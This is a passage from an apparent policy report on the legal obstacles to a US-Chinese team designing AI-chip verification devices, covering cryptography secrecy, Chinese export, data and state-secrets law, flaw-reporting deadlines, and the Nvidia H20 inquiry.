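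A secrecy order forbids disclosing the invention to anyone who did not already know of it. The Shanghai engineer already knows, and she could keep discussing it in China, where the order has no practical force, while her American co-inventor could not explain it to a new member of their own team. The United States has arrangements with a number of allies, but not with China, that allow inventors to file secret applications in each other's patent offices.

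If each half is a separate invention, patenting the two separately would be simpler because each inventor could file at home first. The team could also do without patents. Both governments must be free to inspect and copy the device, so there is little need for anyone to hold exclusive rights to it, and neither section 184 nor Article 19 applies to a research paper.

### The December 2026 dispute over cryptography research

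Since autumn 2026 the US government has been trying to control a kind of research that verification chips depend on. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They named no algorithm and are not publishing their methods.

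Two unnamed sources in a Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said the NSA then went beyond managing disclosure and asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, which they did. One source said Anthropic paused in October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms the request but reports that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

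The NSA is also considering longer-term rules, according to the sources cited by Geo News. People in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking results, and commercial users would find it harder to use AI to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

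Existing law offers no obvious basis for all of this. The classification order covers private findings only if the government gains control of them, for example through a contract. Secrecy orders require a patent application, and export rules restrict transfers to foreigners, not research itself. For now, the NSA seems to depend largely on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly supported the government's right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

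VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. A published attack would also help any criminal who could run it, long before most organisations had replaced their software.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people have reason to trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause at American companies would not stop an adversary from finding the same flaw. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her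 argument doesn't depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument with approval in their statement.

The dispute is partly about how long secrecy would last. One source in Geo News mentions estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027. If the estimates are right, Chinese researchers could find the same weaknesses before that move is complete. That is a good reason to keep the details private for some months and speed up the replacement, but a weak reason to stop looking for weaknesses, because American defenders would then learn of the next one later than they could have.

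The proposed rules would be particularly hard on international teams. The other source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it. The same could happen to a Chinese engineer who found a flaw in a joint design while working with an American AI company.

### Building a chip whose cryptography may fail

If someone learns to forge the signatures used in attestation, a data centre can submit false reports even if its enclosure is perfect. New signature schemes are also at risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an AI-found attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system used HAWK.

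In December 2026 the designers of a verification chip would not know exactly which mathematics to avoid. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies did not say whether their findings affect elliptic curves, which many devices use for signing. The companies did say that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, are unaffected. Those standards are the sensible starting point, but the Chinese team would have to trust two American companies that had consulted the US government on what to disclose. Because the NSA is suspected of having once weakened American standards, the team might reasonably ask for more assurance.

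The device could sign each entry twice, with schemes based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. The verifier could also collect a digest of the log every day. If one scheme failed later, the verifier could still detect changes to old entries by checking them against the digests. Both measures need few resources, and the two sides wouldn't have to agree on which scheme is stronger.

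The designers should also make the signing method replaceable. This is easier in Design B, where operators can swap the whole unit, than in Design A, where the method may be fixed in the silicon of an expensive AI chip. Attackers could use an update mechanism to compromise the device, so the chip should accept new signing code only if both the American and the Chinese teams have approved it.

Replacing the device's signatures works only if someone can tell both teams that it is needed. If an American engineer learned from a classified briefing that the signatures were weak, she could not lawfully tell her Chinese colleagues why they should change them. Even an unexplained request to switch might reveal the secret. If she said nothing, the Chinese side would keep trusting evidence that the US government knew how to forge.

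## China's rules on cryptography and technology exports

US law mostly controls the AI chip that contains a verification feature, and places few restrictions on a circuit block that only produces digital signatures. Chinese law does nearly the opposite. China's export control list has no entry for AI chips, but it covers cryptographic chips above a certain speed, including ones that only produce signatures.

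### The three classes of cryptography

The *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2019) defines cryptography as technologies, products and services for "encryption protection and security authentication". Attestation is a kind of authentication, so a device that only signs counts as cryptography in China, even though the main American export-control entry for encryption doesn't cover it.

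The law divides cryptography according to the information it protects:

- *Core cryptography* protects state secrets up to the highest level, top secret.
- *Common cryptography* protects state secrets up to the next level, secret.
- *Commercial cryptography* protects information that is not a state secret. Companies and private citizens may use it.

Core and common cryptography are state secrets, so Chinese engineers can't show them to American colleagues. A joint design has to use commercial cryptography.

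Commercial data centres, and government ones that hold no state secrets, can use commercial cryptography. But under Article 14 of the Cryptography Law, any information system that stores or processes state secrets must use core or common cryptography for both encryption and authentication. This probably covers most military data centres and the internal systems of many ministries. The Central Military Commission writes separate cryptography rules for the armed forces.

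If Design B were part of a secret system, it would have to sign its log with an algorithm that the American verifier could not examine. The two governments might instead keep the device outside that system and have it report only facts that China had declassified, such as the number of chips in use.

### Certification and source code

The detailed rules for commercial cryptography are in the State Council's *商用密码管理条例* (2023), which revised regulations from 1999. In *企业数字化转型过程中涉及境外商用密码产品的合规之道*, Fu, Zhou and Tan describe a recent shift from approving almost everything case by case to controlling listed items and certifying products. Ordinary research no longer needs approval from the State Cryptography Administration, the national regulator. The regulations encourage voluntary cooperation with foreign investors and forbid officials from forcing technology transfers.

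Certification is voluntary for most cryptography products, so the Shanghai laboratory could build and test a prototype without it. It is compulsory for products that affect national security or the public interest. These must be listed in a catalogue of network and security equipment and pass testing before anyone sells or supplies them.

Operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks whose failure would seriously harm the country, face stricter rules. Where the law requires them to use commercial cryptography, the State Council demands three things:

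- The cryptographic products have passed testing and certification.
- The State Cryptography Administration has reviewed the algorithms, protocols and methods of managing keys.
- The whole system passes a security assessment before it starts operating, and again at least once a year.

The largest AI data centres could well count as critical infrastructure. If a purchase might affect national security, the operator also needs a security review, and can be fined up to ten times the purchase price for using a product that has not passed one.

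Chinese certifiers test cryptographic products against Chinese standards. *商用密码产品认证目录（第一批）* (2020), the first list of products eligible for certification, includes cryptographic cards that plug into a server and lists the Chinese module-security standard they are tested against. Fu and colleagues warn that foreign products may fail certification because they use different algorithms. A Design B unit that supports only American-standard algorithms might therefore be lawful to develop in Shanghai but impossible to install in the data centres where monitoring would matter most under an agreement.

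The relevant Chinese algorithms are SM2 for signatures, SM3 for digests and SM4 for encryption. China has published all three, so American engineers can study and implement them. It has not published SM1, an older cipher that manufacturers supply only inside chips, so a joint design should avoid it.

A joint testing laboratory would need separate official approval to issue test results to the public as proof, under the State Cryptography Administration's *商用密码检测机构管理办法* (2023). Applicants must have existed for at least two years and worked in network security testing for at least one. Companies with foreign investors may apply, but a new American-Chinese laboratory would not qualify for at least two years. The rule does not cover engineers who report results only to their own project partners.

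In China Daily's English text, Article 31 of the *Cryptography Law* (2019) bars cryptography regulators and other relevant departments from demanding source code or similar proprietary information from a company or the body that tests its products. This should reassure American companies, though inspectors may still enter premises and copy contracts and accounts.

The article does not stop a testing body from asking for technical documents that its standard requires. If those documents explain how to develop Design B's encryption, they are 5E002 technology under the EAR. The American team then needs a US licence to send them to a Chinese tester, so Chinese certification can depend on US approval.

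### Bringing prototypes into China

China requires an import licence only for commercial cryptography that encrypts, affects national security or the public interest, and appears on a list from 2020. The list, translated by the Japanese trade-security organisation CISTEC as *商用暗号輸入許可リスト* (2020), covers four kinds of product: encrypting telephones, encrypting fax machines, cipher machines and cards, and equipment for virtual private networks (encrypted tunnels between networks). The last two are covered only if they encrypt at 10 gigabits per second or more.

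Separate chips are not on the list, so a Design A test chip needs no import licence. The twenty Design B units should not need one either, because their main function is monitoring. A fast encryption card sent as a spare part probably would need one.

If customs officers suspect that a shipment contains listed cryptography, they can hold it while the Commerce Ministry and the State Cryptography Administration decide. Routing the units through a bonded zone doesn't avoid the licence requirement. China exempts cryptography in mass-market consumer products from import and export controls, but a specialised inspection device is unlikely to qualify.

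The 2026 edition of the licence catalogue, which customs officers use to identify controlled goods, took effect in January. China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* (2026) compares it with the previous year's and finds about 84 additional items, mostly metals, chemicals and other materials. It reports no change to cryptography.

### When a signing chip becomes a controlled export

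Exports fall under the Commerce Ministry's *中华人民共和国两用物项出口管制清单*, the national list of controlled dual-use items. Its numbering resembles the American list's, and entry 5A002 covers information security there too. A chip that carries out any cryptographic functions falls under the entry if it meets both of these conditions:

- *Key length.* It uses a symmetric cipher with keys of at least 64 bits, a factoring-based algorithm such as RSA with at least 768 bits, or an elliptic-curve algorithm with at least 128 bits.
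- *Speed.* It encrypts at 10 gigabits per second or more with a symmetric cipher, or makes at least 50,000 signatures a second.

Chips with algorithms designed specifically for fields such as electricity, tax, policing or finance are covered at any speed. Nearly all modern cryptography meets the key-length condition, so whether a verification chip is covered usually depends on its speed.

Signing alone should stay well below the limit. If Design A signs a log entry every millisecond, it makes 1,000 signatures a second, which is 2 per cent of the limit.

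Encryption reaches the limit of 10 gigabits per second more easily. A simple AES circuit processes a 128-bit block in about ten clock cycles, or 12.8 gigabits per second at a billion cycles per second. SM4 takes 32 rounds per block, so a similar circuit would reach only 4 gigabits per second. If Design B encrypts everything it copies from a 400-gigabit link, it needs 800 gigabits per second, which is 80 times the limit. If it keeps and encrypts only 1 per cent of the traffic, it needs 8 gigabits per second, and the designers can choose a chip that stays below the limit.

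Design A is harder to classify when the surrounding AI chip has its own fast encryption, as many data-centre chips do. The entry covers chips that "partly or wholly" perform cryptographic functions so, read literally, it makes the whole AI chip a controlled security chip. Only the Commerce Ministry could settle whether it reads the entry that way.

Otherwise, the list has few controls that apply to AI chips. Entry 4A003 covers high-performance computers, but it measures only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. The limit is 8 trillion such operations per second, calculated by multiplying the raw speed by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. An H100 performs about 34 trillion, so a computer containing one exceeds the limit with either multiplier. A chip that does only the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI counts as zero, however fast it is. The list also has no entry for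 the technology behind these computers, so 4A003 does not control the layout of a Chinese AI chip.

Entry 4A003 also includes fast links that combine computers into a larger machine. Design B monitors such links but does not combine computers itself, so it should fall outside the entry.

China also controls the technology for a listed cryptographic chip. Entry 5E002 covers technology specially designed or adapted to develop, produce or use the chip, and the list's definition of technology includes drawings, training and advice. Development includes every stage before production, as it does in the EAR. The controls do not apply to information in the public domain, basic scientific research or the knowledge needed for an ordinary patent application.

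Reports of flaws need separate care because entry 5A004 covers equipment for breaking, weakening or bypassing cryptography, with no minimum speed, and 5E002 covers the related technology. The Shanghai laboratory could probably report without an export licence that Design B leaks its key through changes in power consumption. But if it built special equipment to extract the key, the equipment and the instructions for using it might need a licence, even though Design B did not.

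### When telling a foreigner is an export

The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when a controlled item leaves China or when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides one to a foreign organisation or individual. Since the law also covers technical data, a Chinese citizen who explains listed chip technology to an American visitor in Shanghai is exporting it.

The American deemed-export rule depends on who receives the information. As written, the Chinese rule applies only when the person sharing it is Chinese, but it can apply in any country. If the Shanghai engineer answers a question about a listed encryption circuit at the California workshop, China may require a licence for her answer. Chinese law has no equivalent of the American exemption for deemed exports of AI-chip technology.

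*Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the more detailed rules that took effect in December 2024. Under these rules, the Commerce Ministry decides which items are dual-use and which countries and users may receive them. The ministry can also control foreign-made products that contain specified Chinese items or use specified Chinese technology. If it used this power for cryptographic chips, the California laboratory might need Chinese permission to send a jointly designed device to Japan.

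Even for an unlisted item, an exporter must apply for a licence if it knows, should know or learns from the ministry that the item may endanger China's national security or interests. A device that reports on Chinese data centres is likely to raise that concern, so the Shanghai laboratory should ask the ministry before it sends anything substantial.

China's controls also depend on who the buyer is. In December 2024 the ministry banned dual-use exports to American military users and for military purposes. Jiang, Xiong and Shi (2026), in *中国出口管制的常态化演进*, describe a similar January 2026 measure against Japan that also covers any use that would help strengthen Japan's military. Funding from the US Defense Department could therefore block Chinese contributions of listed items as well as bring the device under the ITAR. Partners on China's lists of sanctioned American companies face further limits.

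### The technology catalogue

China has a second system for technology that is not on the dual-use list. The Commerce Ministry (2025) explains that its catalogue divides controlled technologies into prohibited ones, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which require an export licence. Companies may freely export everything else, but they have to register the contract.

The State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2020) defines a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes technical services and transfers of unpublished know-how. Because the technology must cross the border, a conversation with an American inside China is not clearly an export, but sending the design home with the American would be.

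China added cryptographic security technologies to the catalogue in August 2020 (KPMG, 2021). The addition restricted exports of quantum cryptography and of technology for designing cryptographic chips, including secure design and fast implementations of algorithms. It could cover the Shanghai team's work on either design and, unlike the dual-use list, had no speed threshold.

The restriction probably still applies. The Commerce Ministry's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023) replaced the 2020 amendments with a new catalogue and moved dual-use technologies to the export-control system. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) lists the changes made since, in July 2025, which concern construction, batteries and metals and changed nothing on cryptography. The Shanghai team needs to ask the provincial commerce department whether the restriction still applies,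 and should treat unpublished know-how about secure chip design as restricted until the department answers.

The table shows what the Chinese team would probably need for each exchange. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on how officials read the dual-use list or the technology catalogue.

| Exchange from China | Device below the speed limits | Device at or above them |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Contract registration; licence if it reveals restricted chip-design know-how\* | Dual-use licence, unless already public |
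| Cryptographic code | Contract registration; licence if it reveals restricted know-how\* | Dual-use licence |
| Circuit design files | Restricted-technology licence\* | Dual-use licence |
| Prototype hardware | No licence\* | Dual-use licence |
| Engineers working together | Depends on what they explain | Dual-use licence for unpublished technology, even inside China |
| Reports of flaws found in testing | No export licence for the finding\*; dual-use licence for attack equipment or methods\* | Same, plus a licence for any listed design technology |

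### Steps and time limits

To export a listed cryptographic item, the Shanghai laboratory applies to the Commerce Ministry through the provincial commerce department. It submits identity documents, the contract, a technical description and a certificate stating who will use the item and why. The ministry reviews the application with the State Cryptography Administration and has 45 working days to decide. If the export would significantly affect national security, the public interest or foreign policy, the State Council must approve it, and no deadline applies.

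An ordinary licence covers one export to one user and lasts up to a year, so a team that revised its circuit files every fortnight would have several applications pending at once. The 2024 regulations also allow general licences, which cover repeated exports for up to three years, but only for exporters with a working compliance system. The recipient must promise not to change the item's use or pass it on without Chinese permission, which would complicate handing a finished design to an international inspectorate.

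Restricted technology follows a different route:

1. The laboratory applies for permission to negotiate, and officials decide within 30 working days.
2. If they approve, it receives a letter of intent. Only then may it hold substantive negotiations with the American side and sign a contract.
3. It submits the signed contract, and officials have another 15 working days to decide on the licence. The contract takes effect when they issue it.

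The official deadlines again add up to 45 working days, but the second step causes more difficulty. Engineers usually learn what they need from one another by discussing the design, but the Chinese team would have to identify its restricted know-how before serious discussion began. The partners could start with published algorithms and a general specification, and apply early for approval of the parts that need more than that.

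### How the Trusted Platform Module came to support Chinese algorithms

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that stores keys and signs a record of the software a computer has loaded, a basic form of attestation already used in ordinary computers. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium founded mainly by American companies, wrote the TPM specification.

Version 1.2 of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) specification, first published in 2003, required RSA for signatures and SHA-1 for digests as its main algorithms. A manufacturer couldn't replace them with Chinese algorithms and still follow the specification. At the time, China's 1999 regulations tightly restricted foreign cryptographic products, so computer makers often sold machines in China with the TPM missing or switched off.

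China promoted its own design, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), and published a specification in 2007. The TCM did much the same job as the TPM but used Chinese algorithms, and Lenovo and other Chinese companies put it in computers for the domestic market. It was not compatible with software written for the TPM, and few people used it outside China.

TPM 2.0, which the consortium released in 2014, is more flexible. It gives each algorithm an identifying number, and a chip's commands specify which algorithm to use, so manufacturers can support different sets of algorithms. China had by then published SM2, SM3 and SM4, so the consortium was able to assign them numbers alongside RSA, AES and newer American digests. Nationz, a Chinese chipmaker, produced a TPM 2.0 chip that supports the Chinese algorithms, and the specification became an international standard in 2015.

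A verification team could copy this structure by agreeing on one format for log entries and one procedure for challenging the device, while leaving the choice of algorithm open. The Chinese version could then meet Chinese certification rules without a separate design for everything else.

The TPM's task was easier, however, because each country could buy chips with algorithms it accepted and use them to protect its own computers. Under an AI agreement, the American verifier has to trust a signature from a device in a Chinese data centre, and Chinese officials have to accept the same device, so a choice of algorithms isn't enough if each side trusts only its own.

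If each entry were signed twice, once with China's SM2 algorithm and once with an American-standard one, each government could check the signature it preferred. Double signing also guards against one algorithm being broken. For that purpose, SM2 would be better paired with one of NIST's post-quantum standards than with the elliptic-curve signatures common in American products, which rely on the same kind of mathematics as SM2. Double signing would not protect either side against a manufacturer that kept copies of the private keys, because anyone who had them could forge both signatures.

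## China's rules on data, state secrets and security flaws

A running verification device produces workload logs, copies of network traffic and test results. China's data and secrecy laws regulate this information even if the device itself has cleared every export control, and separate rules limit who may learn about a security flaw. An operator in Shanghai could therefore install Design B lawfully and still need permission before letting an American read its output.

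### Important data and core data

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, defines data as any record of information, so every log entry counts as data. DigiChina's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), sets out two grades of data that matter for verification. Ministries and regions list "important data" in catalogues, based on how much harm a leak would do to national security, the public interest or people's lawful rights. "Core data" is a narrower grade for data related to national security, the "lifelines" of the economy and other major public interests, and the law requires stricter management of it.

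Many sectors have no public catalogue of important data, so companies often have to guess what counts. A national standard on classifying data, GB/T 43697-2024, offers some guidance. Its examples include information that could help someone attack critical infrastructure, as well as source code, chip layouts and test reports connected with China's technological strength or its export controls. A joint verification project could produce all of these.

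Under the Network Data Security Regulations, in force since January 2025, companies must identify and report data that may be important. But when they send data abroad, they have to treat it as important only if an authority has told them that it is or has published a notice saying so. A project can rely on this rule until an authority does either, which could happen as soon as officials realise what the logs contain.

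### The security assessment for sending data abroad

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, assesses the riskier transfers. Its 2024 rules set these thresholds, counting people from 1 January each year:

| Data leaving China | What the sender needs |
|---|---|
| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Personal information of at least 1 million people, or sensitive personal information of at least 10,000 | Security assessment |
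| Personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract filed with the regulator, or certification |
| Personal information of fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | Neither |

Operators of critical information infrastructure generally need an assessment to send any personal information or important data abroad. Data from academic cooperation and cross-border manufacturing is exempt if it contains neither.

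The operator writes its own risk report and applies through the provincial office, which has five working days to check that the application is complete. The CAC then has seven working days to accept it and 45 to decide, and can take longer if the case is complicated. Without an extension, these limits add up to 57 working days, or more than 11 weeks. An approval lasts three years, so one application could cover a steady flow of logs to one verifier. A new recipient or purpose requires a new application.

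The CAC also treats data stored in China as transferred abroad if someone outside China can view or download it. A verifier in California who reads a log stored in Shanghai is therefore receiving exported data, even if the file never leaves the server. A company that unlawfully sends important data abroad faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan (up to about $140,000), and more in serious cases.

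### Logs and test data from a Chinese data centre

Tests in the Shanghai laboratory should raise few legal problems. If the engineers run made-up workloads on one server, the logs contain no personal information and nothing about a real AI company. The main doubt concerns test reports on the device itself, because the national standard mentions test reports.

Logs from a working data centre are much more sensitive. One chip's log for one day reveals little, but a month of logs from 10,000 chips shows how much computing power a company uses for training and when a new model is likely to be ready. Inspectors would also ask for records about the site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists what a company should hand over before an inspection, including an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping logs. A foreign military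 could use these records to plan an attack on the site. Chinese officials would have good grounds to classify such a collection as important data, and perhaps as core data if it covered the country's largest data centres.

Design B also raises a problem with personal information. If it copies traffic from servers that run a popular chatbot, one day's sample could contain messages from more than a million people. Encrypting the copies would not remove the need for an assessment if the foreign verifier had the key.

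The partners could avoid most of this by keeping the raw data in China. In the earlier example of a cluster with 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, a trusted computer at the site could check the registry and release only a few signed totals, such as 7 million chip-hours verified and 200,000 unexplained. The totals might still count as important data, but officials could assess a fixed list of numbers far more easily than open-ended access to logs. The American verifier would have to trust the computer that produced the totals, so both sides would need to examine its design first.

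### Whether a treaty inspector is a law-enforcement body

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, describes the ban as applying to any data stored in mainland China, so it is not limited to important data. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) notes that the ban also binds multinational companies there. The fine can reach 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious.

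The law does not define "law-enforcement body", but BIS almost certainly is one, because its agents investigate export offences. If BIS licensed the twenty Design B prototypes on condition that the Shanghai laboratory report how it used them, the laboratory would need Chinese approval before it sent BIS any reports stored in China. Sending the reports through the California laboratory might not avoid this requirement, because the Chinese authorities could treat that as supplying BIS indirectly.

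It is less clear whether Article 36 covers treaty inspectors. Someone who works for an international inspectorate probably falls outside the wording of the ban, because they check whether a government is keeping an agreement and do not represent a foreign country's police or courts. Nobody faces prosecution under American law as a result of their work. An American official who inspects under a two-country agreement is more likely to be covered, particularly if the official's agency also enforces export controls. The US government could reduce the risk by sending inspectors from an agency without enforcement powers.

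Article 36 also requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to treaties China has joined. An agreement could therefore include advance approval for a defined set of data. It would also have to address the CAC's assessment, because even when an inspector falls outside Article 36, the operator must pass that assessment before providing them with important data.

### State secrets, work secrets and espionage

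The revised State Secrets Law, passed in February 2024, defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that officials have designated through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a set time. The designation requirement gives engineers some protection, because a sensitive fact about a commercial chip isn't a state secret unless officials have designated it. But a foreign engineer usually can't check whether they have.

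The 2024 revision also added "work secrets" to the law. These are matters that government bodies and other covered organisations produce or obtain in their work, which are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. The law requires the organisations to protect them but leaves the detailed rules to separate regulations. If a state-owned company or research institute runs a data centre, the centre's cooling problems, chip failure rates and plans for new servers could all be work secrets. Its staff may then refuse to answer questions that an engineer at a private company would answer.

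The Counter-Espionage Law creates a more serious risk for individuals. Its 2023 revision widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to include illegally obtaining or providing "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, a phrase the law does not define. The law also applies to foreign organisations and individuals with no link to a spy agency. State security officers may search electronic devices and stop suspects from leaving the country.

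In May 2023, Chinese state media reported raids on Capvision, a consultancy that paid Chinese specialists to answer clients' questions. The authorities accused it of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information from people in defence and advanced technology. To an outsider, an interview about how a Chinese AI chip works can look very similar to those consultations.

Suppose an American engineer at a workshop in Shanghai asks how many chips a particular data centre has, which factory made them and how often they fail. A Design B engineer needs the number of chips to decide how many monitoring devices to install, and the failure rate to tell a broken chip from one that someone has removed. The factory's name has little to do with monitoring and might reveal the output of a sanctioned factory. The partners should send such questions in writing before the meeting, so that the operator's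 secrecy office can approve the answers and strike out what the design does not need. Written approval would not bind the state security authorities, but it would help show that the engineers obtained the information openly.

Chinese engineers face the larger criminal risk. Under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreigners normally carries five to ten years in prison, and up to life in especially serious cases. The Supreme People's Court has interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests, so an engineer can commit this offence without revealing a formally designated secret.

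### China's two-day deadline for reporting flaws

China's rules on security flaws in network products took effect in September 2021. Duan and Xie (2021), of the law firm Han Kun, explain that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the CAC and the police ministry issued them. The rules cover hardware as well as software, and apply to suppliers, network operators and people who look for flaws.

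A supplier must report a flaw to MIIT within two days of learning about it, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The supplier's report gives the product's name, model and version, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could cause. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says MIIT's database simultaneously sends this information to a national cybersecurity notification centre and the national internet emergency centre. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency.

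The rules also forbid sharing an unpublished flaw with organisations or individuals abroad, except the product's supplier. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, points out that researchers in China can therefore still warn a foreign manufacturer. Only suppliers have a duty to report flaws to the government within two days. The rules encourage others to report, although Schneier writes that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government.

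Whether the Shanghai laboratory has to report a flaw depends on its role. If it only tests a device that the California laboratory makes, it may tell that laboratory about the flaw and has no two-day deadline. If the two laboratories make the device together, the Shanghai laboratory is probably a supplier and has to report. It could argue that an unsold prototype isn't yet a network product, but that would be risky.

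MIIT suspended Alibaba's cloud company for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a severe software flaw. In November 2021, one of the company's engineers found the flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. MIIT learned of the flaw from others about two weeks later.

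### US limits on sending material back

The EAR have controlled certain hacking tools since March 2022. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", which defeats a device's protections to extract data or make the device run someone else's instructions. Entry 4E001 covers the related technology. The EAR control both for national security reasons, so exports to China need a licence or an exception.

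The technology controls do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The California laboratory can therefore tell the Shanghai engineers who will repair Design B how an attack on it works. This exclusion applies only to technology under 4E001 and does not cover the attack software or notes on how to develop the device's encryption.

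The laboratory could use License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) for the software. ACE allows exports to private recipients in China for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, but not to Chinese government end users. That term includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, so it might cover a private laboratory that tested the device for the Chinese government under an AI agreement.

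### One flaw, hour by hour

Suppose a malformed challenge message makes Design B run an attacker's code and reveal its private key. The device only signs its records, and the Shanghai laboratory, one of its joint makers, is private and unlisted. An engineer at the laboratory confirms the flaw at 9 a.m. on a Monday in December, when it is 5 p.m. on Sunday in California.

| Hour | What happens | Chinese rules | US rules |
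|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer confirms the flaw | The two-day deadline starts | No export has taken place |
| 2 | She describes it to the California laboratory | Allowed, because that laboratory is also a supplier | No licence needed to receive it |
| 16 | The Californians start work on Monday and want an outside expert on the next call | She may not brief the expert, who is neither a supplier nor in China | The Californians may consult another American |
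| 24 | California sends an analysis of the cause | No bar on receiving it | No licence, as vulnerability disclosure |
| 40 | California sends a program that reproduces the attack | No bar on receiving it for repair work | ACE covers it if the recipient is private |
| 48 | The Shanghai laboratory reports to MIIT | The deadline expires | It may report its own findings, but needs a licence to pass on the American program |
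| 240 | The laboratories release corrected firmware and publish the flaw | Allowed once users can get the fix, but without an attack program | The published account is outside the EAR |

The two countries' rules conflict at hour 48, when MIIT may ask for the program that reproduces the attack, because the Shanghai laboratory can't hand over the American one under ACE. The laboratory could write its own program, as long as it didn't build it from controlled American material. It would be safer for the Californians to send only the written analysis, which is usually enough for a competent team to repair the device.

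Microsoft adopted much the same solution in August 2025 for its programme that shares information about flaws with security firms. It stopped giving Chinese companies sample attack code in advance because Chinese law requires them to report flaws to the government. They now receive a general written description when Microsoft releases the fix.

If the Californians find the flaw first, telling their partners starts the same two-day deadline. The Chinese government would then learn how to forge Design B's records eight days before the repair was ready, while the Californians have no general duty to tell the US government. Waiting until the repair is finished would prevent that early disclosure, but it would leave the Chinese side relying on a device its partners knew was broken. If the finding came from government-funded work, US officials could also classify it, and the Californians could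 not then share it. The partners could agree in advance to tell both governments at the same time and to stop relying on the device's records until they had installed the repair.

### The H20 inquiry

On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The US government had agreed to allow H20 sales again about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had reportedly said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain itself and submit documents, but published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

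Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a longer statement on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches into chips because hackers could exploit them. He distinguished kill switches from optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's lost-device finder.

Nvidia's assurance gave Chinese officials no way to check for themselves, and US law restricts the export of the design files they would need. The regulator's suspicion also applies to the purpose of a verification feature, since Design A is meant to report on a chip to a foreign government. Design B could answer part of the objection if it sent records in one direction only and had no circuit for stopping the AI server. Engineers from both sides could confirm this by taking a unit apart.

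Nvidia has since moved closer to what the Chinese regulator feared. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The announcement, on 30 November, presented the requirement as a measure against smuggling. Unlike a hidden circuit, the tool is software that runs in the customer's data centre, but these customers can no longer decline it.

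### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), two months before the H20 inquiry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* (wtfvote.us).

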